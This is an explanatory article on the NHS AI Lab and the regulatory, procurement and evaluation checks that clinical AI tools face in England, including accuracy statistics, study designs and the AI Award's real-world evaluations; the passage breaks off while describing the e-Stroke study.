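# The NHS AI Lab and how the NHS tests and approves clinical AI

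## The checks between an AI tool and an NHS patient

Hospitals and GP practices in the National Health Service (NHS) use machine-learning software to read scans, calculate patients' risk of disease and draft clinical notes. From 2019 the NHS AI Lab, a national programme that has since closed, paid for the development and testing of such software in England and helped to create the rules for judging it. Under those rules, several bodies separately check an AI tool, meaning any machine-learning product that an NHS organisation buys or uses, and no single approval covers all the checks. The law requires some of them, and the rest are advice that a hospital can choose not to follow.

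These checks are under revision. In September 2026 a commission chaired by a hospital doctor and a GP reported to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK regulator of medical devices. The chairs wrote in the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that any technology "has to prove its worth". The government accepted all 44 recommendations the following month, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The existing checks apply until new rules replace them.

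### The NHS in England and its buyers

England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland each run their own health service. England's spent £202.9 billion in 2024/25, according to a June 2026 briefing from the House of Lords Library. The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) sets policy, and a national body, NHS England, oversees the service day to day. NHS England passes most of its budget to integrated care boards, which plan and pay for the care of everyone in their area. NHS England's *Integrated care in your area* records that six new boards replaced twelve of the 42 on 1 April 2026, leaving 36. The boards pay NHS trusts, which run hospitals, mental health care and community services, and they also commission care from GP practices.

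A Health Bill that would abolish NHS England had reached committee stage in the House of Lords by late October 2026, according to the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026). Dunton (2026) reported in *DHSC details timeline for completion of NHS England 'merger'* that DHSC has told its staff it expects the merged department to start work in April 2027. DHSC's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026) lists data and digital functions among those that would pass from NHS England to the health secretary, who would presumably also take over the digital standards that NHS England now sets for buyers.

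Trusts, practices and boards mostly choose their own products, sometimes in groups. DHSC supplies standard questions and scoring criteria for buying medical technology, including AI. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied one large round of purchases in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025), using 51 interviews and 166 documents. That round began in July 2023, when NHS England launched a £21 million fund to put chest-imaging AI into 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. Suppliers first had to win a place on a national list by showing that they met MHRA, data protection and cyber security requirements. Regional imaging networks then ran competitions, each with four to nine bids, and every participating trust had to take the product its network chose.

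The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their members. Some appointed a lead trust to sign, and in others each trust signed its own. NHS England had expected signatures by November 2023. The contracts for the three networks that the researchers studied most closely were signed in March, May and September 2024, and by June 2025 the tools were running in 43 of the 66 trusts. The selection panels brought together radiologists, radiographers and IT specialists, but some members told the researchers that they weren't confident they could tell one AI bid from another. Their doubts matter because local panels like these weigh much of the evidence.

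### Four questions before use

The checks address four questions, listed here in logical order. The checks do not always happen in that order. A trust may, for example, pilot a product before any national body has given an opinion on it.

| Question | Main checks | Who is responsible | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the manufacturer sell it? | Conformity mark and registration, if the tool is a medical device | Manufacturer, independent approved body for higher-risk devices, MHRA | Law |
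| Is it worth using? | National guidance and evidence standards | NICE, then the buyer | Advice |
| Is it safe and secure to install? | Clinical safety standards, data protection, DTAC form | Manufacturer and buyer | Law, except for the DTAC form, which is in effect a condition of purchase |
| Does it work here? | Local validation, pilot, monitoring | The trust or practice | Mostly advice |

**May the manufacturer sell it?** This check applies only to medical devices. According to the NHS Innovation Service's *Digital healthcare technologies guide*, software is likely to be a medical device if it produces a diagnosis or prognosis, influences decisions about treatment, or works with another device or a medicine. Whether it counts as one depends largely on its intended purpose, the manufacturer's statement of what the product is for, which also helps determine its risk class. Makers of the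 lowest-risk devices assess their own products, while an independent organisation called an approved body assesses the rest. A device that passes carries a UKCA mark or its European equivalent, the CE mark, which Great Britain still recognises with some limits. The manufacturer must also register with the MHRA, and anyone can look up the entry.

The mark indicates that the device is safe, performs as its maker intends and has benefits that outweigh its risks. It does not establish that patients do better with the device than with existing care, or that the price is reasonable. Buyers have no right to the technical documents that support the mark. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *All adopters' guidance*, to which the MHRA and other national bodies contribute, advises buyers to ask for them and notes that the developer may refuse.

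**Is it worth using?** The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges clinical benefit and value for money. It publishes guidance on particular technologies. For products it has not examined, it offers buyers an Evidence Standards Framework, which lists the evidence a digital product should have. The AI and Digital Regulations Service classes a review of this evidence as "best practice", meaning that it is essential but not legally required.

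NICE assessed AI software that analyses chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer and found too little supporting data. It used an early value assessment, its faster process for promising products with limited evidence. According to draft guidance for hospitals from the Royal College of Radiologists, NICE advised the NHS to use the software only in research or with money from outside core budgets. Meanwhile, NHS England's £21 million fund was paying trusts to install AI for chest imaging. A special national fund may well count as non-core money, so the two positions do not necessarily conflict. But a hospital that read both could not easily have told whether the evidence was good enough to act on.

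**Is it safe and secure to install?** Two clinical risk standards are legally binding in England. DCB0129 requires the developer to assess the hazards of its product, and DCB0160 requires the adopting organisation to assess the hazards of using it in its own service. NHS England is reviewing both. Data protection law also applies. Under the radiation regulations, only a qualified human can be responsible for the clinical evaluation of an X-ray or CT scan, so software may support that person but not legally replace them. The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and care providers in England, enforces this rule.

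Buyers gather much of the paperwork through the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC), a standard form on safety, data protection, security, compatibility with other systems and ease of use. NHS England describes the form as "not legally required" in *Using the Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, but several of the duties it covers are legal ones. NHS England also tells buyers, in *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)*, to carry out the assessment before they purchase or deploy a product, even for a free trial. A supplier without a completed form is therefore unlikely to make a sale. NHS England says buyers must still judge for themselves whether a product is good value and suits their setting.

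An AI tool may have been trained on data from other hospitals, with different scanners and patients, so the AI and Digital Regulations Service recommends local validation. The trust runs the tool on its own records, checks the results for particular groups of patients and adjusts the settings if necessary. It can also test the tool in silent mode, where the tool processes live cases but staff do not act on its output. The trust may then run a pilot, with start and end dates and criteria for success or failure set in advance. The law does not require any of these steps, but CQC inspectors may want to see that a provider has deployed a technology safely, trained its staff and set up a way to report incidents.

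### Why accuracy depends on the clinic

Manufacturers usually describe a diagnostic tool's accuracy with two percentages. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it does not flag. A doctor looking at an alert needs a different figure, the *positive predictive value*, which is the share of flagged people who have the disease. This depends on both the tool and the prevalence, which is how common the disease is among the people tested.

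Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and a service uses it on 10,000 people, of whom 1%, or 100, have cancer. The tool finds 90 of the cancers and misses 10. It also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 people without cancer, so only 90 of its 1,080 alerts, about 8%, are correct. If a clinic uses the same tool on patients of whom 10% have cancer, half of the alerts are correct.

| Among 10,000 people | 1% have cancer | 10% have cancer |
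|---|---|---|
| Cancers present | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cancers found | 90 | 900 |
| Cancers missed | 10 | 100 |
| False alarms | 990 | 900 |
| Alerts that are right | 90 of 1,080 (8%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) |

The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The left-hand column is closer to screening people without symptoms, and the right-hand column is closer to a clinic for patients whom GPs have referred with worrying symptoms. For half its alerts to be correct in the 1% population, the tool would need a specificity of about 99.1% at the same sensitivity.

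Laboratory tests can hide this because developers often assemble test sets with far more disease than any clinic sees. A run of ordinary scans would contain too few cancers to measure sensitivity well. If half the cases in the set are cancers, nine in ten of the tool's alerts will be right, compared with about one in twelve for the same tool at 1% prevalence.

Sensitivity and specificity can also shift. A tool trained on large, obvious tumours may do worse where most tumours are small, and a new scanner can alter the images enough to affect the result. Many tools produce a score and raise an alert when it is above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off catches more cancers but also causes more false alarms, so a hospital that changes it changes both sensitivity and specificity.

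Even a tool that performs exactly as advertised may add little. If the clinic's radiologists would have found 85 of those 90 cancers unaided, the tool adds only five. The clinic has to weigh those five against the staff time, follow-up tests and worry caused by the 990 false alarms. Whether the tool is worth using depends on how serious a missed cancer is and how much spare capacity the clinic has, and the accuracy figures measure neither.

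### What different studies can establish

The evidence behind an AI tool ranges from quick computer tests to trials that take years. The cheapest kind is a *test on stored data*. Researchers run the tool on old cases where the answer is already known, for example from a biopsy, and count its hits and misses. They should use cases that were not used to train the tool, but if those cases come from the same hospitals as the training data, the tool may score better than it would elsewhere, because the scanners and patients are similar.

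*External validation* repeats the test on data from sites that weren't involved in developing the tool. A tool that performs well at several such sites is more likely to perform well at the next. But the study still tests the software on its own, and in most NHS uses a clinician decides what to do with the output.

In a *reader study*, doctors or radiographers interpret a set of cases with and without the tool's help, and researchers compare the results. This can reveal that clinicians ignore correct alerts or defer to wrong ones. But the setting is artificial, because the readers know that no patient depends on their answers and the set usually contains more disease than a normal day's work.

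To learn what happens to patients, researchers have to study a working service. A *before-and-after study* compares results, such as the time from scan to diagnosis, before and after a hospital starts using the tool. It is fairly cheap and reveals practical problems that laboratory tests would miss. But other changes can also affect the results. If the hospital hired two radiologists in the same month, or cleared a winter backlog, waiting times would have fallen even without the tool. Comparing the hospital with similar ones that did not adopt the tool helps, although those hospitals may differ in ways that nobody has measured.

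A *randomised trial* deals with that problem by assigning patients, or whole clinics, at random to care with the tool or care without it. If the groups are large enough, they should be alike in everything else, so researchers can attribute a clear difference in outcomes to the tool. Trials are slow and expensive, and they have to be very large when the outcome is rare, as cancer is in screening. The manufacturer may also update the software before the results appear. Even a good trial in one set of hospitals does not show that the tool will read another hospital's scans equally well, so a trust still has reason to test the product on its own patients.

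## What the NHS AI Lab was and what it left behind

When the government announced the NHS AI Lab on 8 August 2019, few AI tools had reached everyday NHS care. NHSX (2019), the digital unit that was to host the Lab, wrote that most examples were "at best, proofs of concept" working in small, tightly controlled settings. The Lab was meant to get more AI tools into use without lowering safety and ethical standards.

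The government promised £250 million. Its announcement, *Health Secretary announces £250 million investment in artificial intelligence* (2019), listed eight things the Lab might do. Some concerned diagnosis, such as getting faster results from mammograms and brain scans. Others concerned running the service, such as forecasting the need for beds, drugs and surgery, or automating paperwork. The Lab might also inspect algorithms the NHS was already using.

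NHSX, then only a few months old, brought together digital teams from DHSC and NHS England. It ran the Lab in partnership with the Accelerated Access Collaborative, a body that helps bring new treatments and technologies into the NHS. NHS England absorbed NHSX in February 2022 and the Lab moved with it, although DHSC remained a joint owner of the programme.

### How much it cost and when it ended

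Published accounts give four different totals for the Lab's budget. Ministers promised £250 million. A spending review later cut this to £143.5 million, according to *Independently evaluating the impact of the NHS AI Lab* by NHS Arden & GEM, an NHS support organisation whose economists worked on the evaluation described below. In May 2024 NHS England told journalists the total was £139 million, including £14.5 million for the 2024/25 financial year, as Digital Health News reported in *DHSC slashes investment in NHS AI Lab by £111m* (2024). Neither source explains the £4.5 million difference. The Usher Institute's *Independent evaluation highlights impact and future potential of NHS AI Lab* gives the fourth figure, £170 million, as the funding at launch. The safest reading is that the government promised £250 million and the Lab had about £140 million.

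The cut probably affected the Lab's smaller programmes most. In September 2020, NHS England's *The NHS AI Lab* described the main grant scheme, the AI Award, as worth £140 million over three years. If all of that was to come from the original £250 million, £110 million remained for everything else. By 2024 the Award accounted for £113 million of the £139 million total, leaving £26 million for regulation, ethics, imaging and the Lab's other work.

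*Large-scale system-level digitalisation initiatives in the National Health Service in England* (Cresswell and Williams, 2026) gives the Lab's dates as 2019 to 2024, while NHS England's *AI knowledge repository* gives them as 2020 to 2025. The two ranges can be reconciled because ministers announced the Lab in 2019 but its main programmes started in 2020. The AI Award then finished in 2024, while the last annual budget covered the year to March 2025.

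### What each part did

Most of the money went to the AI Award. The Accelerated Access Collaborative ran it with the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which funds health research for the government, and made three rounds of grants to companies and NHS research teams between 2020 and 2023. The first round attracted more than 500 applications, and 42 projects shared £50 million.

NHS England's *Planning and implementing real world AI evaluations* describes the Award's four phases. Phase 1 paid for design and feasibility tests, and Phase 2 for further development and clinical validation. Phase 3 covered a tool's first use in live care. In Phase 4, several sites used the tool while researchers studied it in routine care, which is called a real-world evaluation. Thirteen products had such evaluations.

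Sources differ slightly on the number of grants. The Department of Health and Social Care's contract for evaluating the Lab, *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form and Order Schedules)* (2024), records 86 projects, with £102 million invested and £123 million committed. Digital Health News reported 83 projects and £113 million a few months later. The funding figures are compatible if the Lab was still paying out money it had already committed, but neither source explains the difference of three projects.

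The **imaging programme** tried to make it easier for hospitals to buy and use AI that reads scans. Its first product was the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, which opened in April 2020, when developers had few images of the new disease. By September it held more than 29,000 images from 80 UK sites, and companies and researchers were training algorithms on them. The Lab also planned a separate set of images for testing those algorithms, so that developers could check how well their software worked on UK patients who were not in its training data. Buyers would also have test results that did not depend on which cases the developer chose.

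The NHS AI Lab's Skunkworks team ran short, free experiments for NHS and social care organisations. Lab staff sometimes did the work themselves and sometimes paid contractors. They also sponsored 12-week projects with outside suppliers, which produced a technical report and working code that anyone could reuse. One project, Data Lens, built a single search tool for information about several databases. The team had completed 20 projects when it closed to new ones at the end of 2022. These were proofs of concept that needed much more work to become products a hospital could buy.

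The AI Ethics Initiative funded research and practical trials, mainly on how AI might widen health inequalities, according to NHS England's *NHS Lab AI Lab Ethics Initiative*. An average accuracy figure can hide a tool's poorer results for some groups of patients.

One of its projects was an algorithmic impact assessment, a structured way for a development team to work out whom a system might harm before anyone uses it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI, designed it for the Lab in 2022 for teams that wanted access to NHS images. A team would first answer written questions about its project's possible benefits and harms, then discuss them in a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise its answers. The committee that controlled the data would consider the completed assessment when deciding whether to grant access. The assessment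 would then become public, and the team would revisit it as the project changed.

The design relied on developers' need for data. A company that wanted the images would have to complete the assessment, whereas it could ignore voluntary principles. But the assessment came early and dealt with plans, so it could not establish whether the finished tool was accurate for any particular group of patients.

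In 2020 the Lab said it was working with regulators on a "joined up regulatory advice and approval service". The result was the AI and Digital Regulations Service. The MHRA, NICE and the CQC run it with the Health Research Authority, which approves research in the NHS. The service is a website with one set of guidance for developers and another for adopters, the organisations that buy or use the technology.

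The approval half of the plan did not happen. Developers can now learn about the main requirements in one place, which saves small companies the work of finding out which rules apply to them. They still have to satisfy each of the four bodies separately, and having the information in one place does not change how much evidence each body requires.

The Lab also published a buyer's guide in 2020, with ten questions for NHS organisations to consider before buying an AI product. Inspecting algorithms already in use, an idea from 2019, is not the stated task of any programme in the department's 2024 description of the Lab.

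### The University of Edinburgh evaluation

A review in October 2023 recommended a formal evaluation of the whole Lab. By then the programme was four years old and had committed most of its money. In May 2024, DHSC gave the work to a University of Edinburgh team led by Kathrin Cresswell, a professor of digital innovation in health. Contracts Finder (2024) lists the contract at £473,937.73, or about 0.3% of the Lab's budget. The study ran from March to December 2024, and the university published the report on 29 April 2025.

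The design was largely retrospective, which means that the researchers mostly reconstructed events after they had happened. They read 1,021 documents, including business cases, minutes and earlier evaluations, and observed 12 meetings and workshops. They also carried out 85 interviews:

| Group | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| NHS England staff | 22 |
| Academics | 15 |
| Suppliers | 14 |
| DHSC staff | 8 |
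| Former Lab staff | 6 |
| Regulators | 3 |
| Others | 17 |

Many of these people had worked on the programme, sold products through it or helped to pay for it. They knew most about what had happened, but they had reasons to want the programme to look worthwhile. The researchers looked for people with dissenting views, which offsets some of the risk of bias. Few of the people were regulators, which is a weakness because much of the Lab's lasting work concerned regulation.

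The Department of Health and Social Care wanted an outside team to evaluate the Lab impartially. But the contract required the evaluators to discuss drafts of their plans, interview questions and reports with the Lab and to obtain formal sign-off, and it tied payment to the Lab's approval. Although the researchers still reported serious problems, the arrangement gave the Lab some influence over the questions and how the findings were worded.

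The report credited the Lab with "considerable progress" in supporting new technology and learning how to introduce it, according to Digital Health News' *Evaluation of NHS AI Lab calls for national support for AI initiatives* (2025). But it described the wider digital transformation of health and care as "slow and uneven".

Most of the obstacles to wider use had little to do with the algorithms. Hospitals were unsure how to buy AI tools, and many had computer systems and data that were too poor to support them. COVID-19, changes of leadership and government reorganisations interrupted the work, and the organisations involved often wanted different things from it. Mozaffar, one of the evaluators, concluded that the barriers "weren't technical". This slightly overstates the point, since poor data and old computer systems are technical problems, though a better algorithm would not fix them.

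The researchers also criticised the choice of projects. Computer Weekly's *Edinburgh University evaluation of NHS AI Lab finds early promise* quotes the report as saying that many were in popular areas such as diagnostics and did not always help with larger needs such as resource planning. The government's own list in 2019 had included forecasting demand for beds and surgery. Diagnostic tools are attractive for a grant scheme because a developer can test one on stored scans and report its accuracy within months. A bed-planning system has to be proven in a working hospital, where many other things affect the result.

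Writing about the evaluation's findings, Cresswell and Rose Taylor, an executive director at NHS Arden & GEM, say that many of the most successful projects fixed a problem in an existing service "without radical redesign". They also say that the biggest benefits came from tools that transformed services rather than automated single tasks. Both can be true if "transformation" includes modest changes to how a team works. But they add that the more ambitious projects often ran out of time to demonstrate their benefits, so the case for large-scale redesign rests partly on expected benefits.

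### The £44 million estimate

Hospitals across a region used one diagnostic tool in unplanned care, where it helped staff make urgent treatment decisions. The evaluators estimated that the tool saved more than £44 million across 150,000 patients, while the project cost £1.25 million.

The saving came from "efficiencies in longer term care and patient outcomes", according to the press release that Health Tech Digital carried. The economists were therefore estimating care that patients would not need later because they had received better treatment at the start. This is a standard and sensible way to value a health technology, but it does not mean that hospitals spend £44 million less, because a ward that avoids some admissions usually fills the beds with other patients.

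The result of a model of this type depends heavily on estimates of how many patients did better because of the tool and how much less care each of them later needed. Averaged over all 150,000 patients, the saving is about £293 each, but most of them would probably have received the same treatment without the tool. If only 1% of the 150,000 benefited, the saving to the health and care system would have to be about £29,000 for each patient who did. That is conceivable for a patient who avoids a serious disability, but very unlikely for one who goes home a day earlier.

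The accounts by NHS Arden & GEM and by Cresswell and Taylor omit these inputs, the name of the tool, the number of years the savings cover and the comparison the economists used. An outsider cannot check the £44 million without those details.

However, the exact figure may not matter much for this project, which would have paid for itself even if the true saving had been only 3% of the estimate. That conclusion could still be wrong if the tool made no difference and patients did better for some other reason, or if the £1.25 million leaves out large costs such as staff time and later licence fees.

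### What the evaluation can show about value for money

Judging whether the Lab was worth its cost requires knowing what would have happened without it. Many projects had no baseline, a record of the state of the service before the tool was introduced. One manager told the researchers that the business case "sort of promised a lot" but did not lead to baseline measures. A policymaker complained that officials "genuinely just want to measure something". Without a baseline, an evaluator could not tell whether a later improvement came from the tool or from a trend that had begun years earlier.

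For example, Mozaffar reports that hospitals using one AI tool gave 5.7% of stroke patients a thrombectomy, an operation to remove a clot from the brain, compared with 3.6% nationally. Keener or better-equipped stroke units may have adopted the tool first, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference the tool caused. Researchers had better evidence from figures before and after adoption, which showed that the rate at participating sites rose from 2.3% to 4.6%, with smaller increases elsewhere, according to Digital Health News' *AI tool helps spot deadly clots in stroke patients faster, study shows*.

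Mozaffar also reports that another tool changed clinical decisions in nearly 8% of cases involving lung nodules, small growths that may or may not be cancer. Most of the changes involved nodules that clinicians would probably have dismissed. Whether the changes helped depends on how many of the nodules turned out to be cancer.

Selection is also a problem, because the economists concentrated on mature products from the AI Award whose benefits they could estimate with some confidence. That was a reasonable use of limited time, but such products are likely to be the successes. The Lab's £143.5 million also paid for projects that failed and for regulatory work whose benefits are hard to price. The best-documented saving, £44 million, is less than a third of that budget. But a research programme does not need most of its projects to succeed. Four savings of that size would more than cover the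 Lab's cost, and some benefits may not have appeared by the end of 2024.

The Lab as a whole also had no comparison group. England had only one such lab, and companies might have developed some of the same tools with private money. DHSC acknowledged this in the contract and suggested that the evaluators look at national and international trends instead. Even if those trends showed England moving faster than other countries, they would not show that the Lab was the reason.

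The Usher Institute nevertheless announced "early evidence of returns on investment for taxpayers". That claim is fair for a few products but unproven for the programme as a whole. Cresswell and Williams were more cautious a year later, leaving the quantitative results out of their 2026 paper because missing baselines and comparisons had made that work "limited in scope and robustness".

The interviews and documents are much stronger evidence about how the Lab worked. Suppliers, officials and hospital staff independently described confusion over purchasing, and the minutes support their accounts, so there is little reason to doubt them. Ramsay and colleagues, a different team studying different hospitals, later documented similar delays in the chest-imaging purchases.

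### The Lab beside two earlier programmes

Cresswell and Williams had also evaluated two earlier attempts to digitise the NHS in England, and their 2026 paper compares all three. The National Programme for IT tried to give every patient an electronic record through a few large central contracts. It became notorious for delays and rising costs. The Global Digital Exemplar programme instead paid digitally advanced hospitals to improve further and paired them with others that could copy their methods.

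| | National Programme for IT | Global Digital Exemplars | NHS AI Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 2002–2011 | 2017–2021 | 2019–2024 |
| Funding | £12.7 billion | £302 million | £143.5 million |
| Length of evaluation | 3 years | 3 years | 8 months |
| Observations by researchers | 590 | 217 | 12 |

In programme after programme, ministers announced ambitious timetables, and officials started work before anyone had taken proper baseline measurements. Leaders and priorities then changed, and each programme ended before its long-term effects were visible. Researchers kept identifying similar lessons, but the next programme rarely applied them.

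In the comparison, the exemplar programme did best on learning. It released money in stages as hospitals showed progress, and it used evaluation findings to adjust its plans. One hospital told the researchers that it had done in a year what had taken its partner five. The Lab commissioned its evaluation so late that the findings could change little. The researchers also write that the Lab lacked the central coordination of the other two programmes, but NHS Arden & GEM praises its "pivotal role in coordinating" AI development. The two judgements may concern different things, because the Lab brought regulators and developers together while its own parts remained fairly separate.

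The Lab had one advantage. Many AI tools do a narrower job than electronic records and can help sooner, because electronic records bring benefits only after a hospital has reorganised much of its work around them.

Cresswell and Williams conclude that governments should invest first in basic infrastructure, then in shared learning, and then in advanced innovation. The Lab's experience supports starting with infrastructure, since AI tools ran into problems where hospital systems were poor. It supports the strict order less strongly, because some of the Lab's tools apparently worked well in hospitals with their existing infrastructure. The method also favours similarities, because Cresswell and Williams chose themes that came up strongly in all three evaluations, even though the programmes differed enormously in size and purpose. Their finding about baselines is harder to dismiss, because the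 problem limited their own work in each evaluation.

### What is still in use

The AI and Digital Regulations Service is the Lab's most important surviving product for anyone who develops or buys an AI tool. NHS England's *AI knowledge repository A–Z of resources* directs staff to it and to the buyer's guide, which is still dated April 2020. The list also includes Data Lens from the Skunkworks team and the STANDING Together recommendations on bias in health data, which the Lab helped to fund. It has no entry for the chest imaging database or the algorithmic impact assessment. NHS England is not promoting these two to buyers, though some people may still use them.

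Some of the tools the Lab paid for have outlasted it. The stroke-imaging software, made by Brainomix, was in use across a network of more than 70 hospitals by December 2025, according to NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

NHS England still has a national AI team. It runs the AI Ambassador Network, a group of about 12,500 people who share advice on using AI in health and social care, and it keeps the Lab's case studies online. The website that held the Lab's own pages has not been updated since 31 March 2026, and NHS England's *Website retirement* gives December 2026 as the deadline for taking it offline. The National Archives has a full copy.

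## How the AI Award tested products in working hospitals

The AI Award's four phases ran from feasibility tests to use at several hospitals. A Phase 1 grant was worth up to £150,000 and lasted six to 12 months. Later grants had no maximum value and typically lasted one to three years in Phase 2 and one to two years in Phase 3. A team that succeeded in one phase could bid for the next if money remained. Phase 4 was for products that companies could already sell but that had "insufficient evidence to merit large-scale commissioning or deployment", according to NHS England's *AI in Health and Care Award winners*.

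NHS England arranged an independent study of each of the 13 Phase 4 products from the first two rounds. A third round added Galen Breast, which examines breast tissue samples, and GI Genius, which looks for growths during a colonoscopy. NHS England's published account of the method covers only the first 13 products.

| Product | What it does | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Veye | Finds and measures lung nodules on CT scans | University of Edinburgh, Hardian Health |
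| e-Stroke | Interprets brain scans after a stroke and shares them between hospitals | Oxford's health innovation network |
| RITA | Sorts GP referrals to hospital | Unity Insights, University of Surrey |
| Minuteful Kidney | Reads a home urine test through a phone | Midlands and Lancashire Commissioning Support Unit |
| DrDoctor | Predicts who will miss an appointment | London South Bank University |
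| Zio patch | Detects irregular heart rhythms from a wearable patch | King's Technology Evaluation Centre |
| Mia | Reads mammograms | King's Technology Evaluation Centre |
| Optos AI | Looks for diabetic eye disease in images of the retina | Midlands and Lancashire Commissioning Support Unit |
| EchoGo Pro | Analyses ultrasound images of the heart under stress | London South Bank University |
| DERM | Assesses images of skin lesions for cancer | Unity Insights, University of Surrey |
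| eHub | Sorts requests for GP appointments | Swansea University |
| Paige | Looks for cancer in prostate tissue samples | University of York |
| HealthVCF | Finds spinal fractures on CT scans | King's Technology Evaluation Centre |

Eight of the products analyse medical images, three do administrative work, and the other two are tests that patients wear or use at home. No single measure of success could fit them all, so each study needed its own design.

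### Designing the studies

If NICE was likely to judge a product later, its scientific advice team first compared the existing evidence with the Evidence Standards Framework. The team listed the gaps and the main research questions, and an independent evaluator designed a study to fill the gaps. For other products, evaluators took advice from the teams that would use the results, which were the national programme teams for breast and eye screening and hospital procurement teams for administrative tools.

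NICE's *Accelerated Access Collaborative*, a case study of this process, describes how the process changed the plan for the skin-lesion product. The evaluators had intended to run a cost-benefit analysis, which measures both costs and benefits in pounds. The framework instead called for a cost-utility analysis, which measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that combines length and quality of life. Without this change, the team might have spent two years producing a result that NICE could not readily use.

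An Evaluation Advisory Group then reviewed each design. Its members came from NICE, the UK National Screening Committee and universities, and included experts in patient and public involvement. Evaluators had two months to refine their study's scope and, once the group approved it, another two months to write a detailed plan.

Research approval and hospital contracts took a long time. Some teams classed their work as service evaluation, which does not need approval from the Health Research Authority, then found that hospitals and national data holders would not release data without that approval. Evaluators, companies and hospitals also disagreed about who could pass patient data to whom. NHS England now advises allowing at least two years for a study at several sites.

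Some of the studies were weaker because NHS England commissioned the evaluations after it had chosen the winning projects and the companies had settled their plans for installing the products. This limited the evaluators' choice of hospitals and their time to collect data. Suppliers rather than hospitals led the projects, and some hospitals had little staff time or motivation to take part.

The evaluators were independent of the companies but worked closely with them. Hardian Health's *Hardian and Aidence partner with University of Edinburgh for NHS AI Award* (2021) presented the Veye study as a partnership with the product's maker and quoted the chief investigator as saying "We hope to prove" that the software could improve the detection and management of nodules. Researchers who hope for a result can still test it fairly, but that hope made the advisory group's review more important.

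### The eight domains

Each team had to consider its product under eight headings, which NHS England called domains.

| Domain | What evaluators asked |
|---|---|
| Safety | What are the main risks, and how do the company and hospital manage them? |
| Accuracy | How often is the tool right in routine use? |
| Effectiveness | Does it change patients' health, their experience or the running of the service? |
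| Value | What does it cost, and what are the benefits worth? |
| Fit with sites | Does it meet a local need, and do staff and patients accept it? |
| Implementation | Why did the hospital adopt it, and what got in the way? |
| Feasibility of scaling up | Could it work in hospitals with other computer systems and ways of working? |
| Sustainability | Can the NHS keep using it, given its price and the need to retrain the model? |

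The projects studied some domains more than others. According to NHS England's count of the questions they had in common, all 13 examined the economic case, but only nine compared the tool's accuracy with current care, and only seven asked whether it affected patients' outcomes. Some of these gaps are reasonable, since software that predicts missed appointments makes no diagnosis. But any economic model needs an estimate of the tool's benefit, and if the study does not measure it, the economists have to take a figure from elsewhere or assume one.

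Saving staff time also does not necessarily help patients sooner. In *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy*, a study separate from the 13 evaluations, Baeza, Hindmarsh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 staff at five English cancer centres about AI that outlines the organs radiation should avoid. Staff were very positive and said the tools saved them time, but patients did not move through treatment faster. The centres were treating more people and still working to the same target dates. The tools may well have helped them cope with that demand, which a study of waiting times alone would not show.

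All the Phase 4 teams combined figures with interviews or surveys, partly to work out what had caused a change. For example, the e-Stroke platform interprets scans but also lets doctors at another hospital see them, and sharing images might speed up treatment without any AI. Interviews could also show who benefited. One interim report on a tool for CT scans suggested that it would make junior radiologists more confident and probably do little for senior ones, so the benefit to a hospital would depend on who reads its scans.

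### Why only two studies were randomised trials

Evaluators planned two of the 13 studies as cluster randomised trials, which randomly assign whole sites rather than individual patients. The other 11 were before-and-after studies, some of which included comparison hospitals without the tool.

Several of the reasons were practical. Some hospitals already had the product, so nobody could assign it at random. Others might drop out, which does more damage to a trial than to a looser design. In a stepped-wedge trial, every hospital gets the tool but in a random order, and those still waiting serve as the comparison. Some projects rejected this design because they did not want to delay installation.

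NHS England also argues that before-and-after designs suit AI better because they allow companies to update their software during the study. This argument is weak because randomising which hospitals get the product doesn't require the company to freeze the version. A trial can let the company update the software as usual and compare hospitals that have it with hospitals that don't. In both designs the result is an average over the versions in use. If an update arrives halfway through a before-and-after study, the evaluators must also separate its effect from other changes in the hospital that month, which would be easier with randomised comparison hospitals.

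A better argument for before-and-after studies is that randomisation gives little protection when a trial has only eight hospitals, because chance can easily put the best-staffed ones in the same group. A before-and-after study compares each hospital with its own past, which removes the effect of any difference that stays constant, such as size or location. Adding comparison hospitals also helps account for national trends, though the hospitals with the tool may already have been improving faster.

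The Award created some of the obstacles itself. If NHS England had brought in evaluators before companies made their plans, it could have randomly chosen which hospitals received a new product first. This would not have helped in hospitals that already had the product.

NHS England nevertheless recommends that future programmes encourage before-and-after designs. Its advice draws on a review by Unity Insights, which also evaluated two of the products. The review ran from October 2022 to March 2023, when only four of the 13 projects had interim results. The reviewers could see which designs were easier to run, but not yet which would give convincing answers.

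Any design also has to allow for a settling-in period while hospitals adjust the tool's cut-offs and staff learn to use it. A Swedish study of the same stroke software, *Implementation of an AI-supported decision-making tool in a high-volume stroke system*, analysed this period separately. The median time from brain scan to the start of clot removal fell from 47 minutes to 36 while staff were learning, and then to 35. Nearly all of the gain in that hospital came during the settling-in period, but evaluators can't assume that will happen in other hospitals.

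### e-Stroke and the national rise in treatment

Thrombectomy, the clot-removal operation, is available only at specialist centres. Most stroke patients in England go first to their nearest hospital, where staff have to recognise when a large artery is blocked and transfer the patient quickly. Up to 15% of stroke patients may be eligible, but a 2024 national audit found that 3.9% had the operation. e-Stroke, now called Brainomix 360 Stroke, was meant to help local hospitals identify more eligible patients.

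Randomisation was difficult because some hospitals already used e-Stroke or a competitor, and there was resistance to switching products or waiting. The evaluators instead planned a six-month study of how each hospital worked beforehand, and a comparison of some participating hospitals with similar ones that lacked the software.

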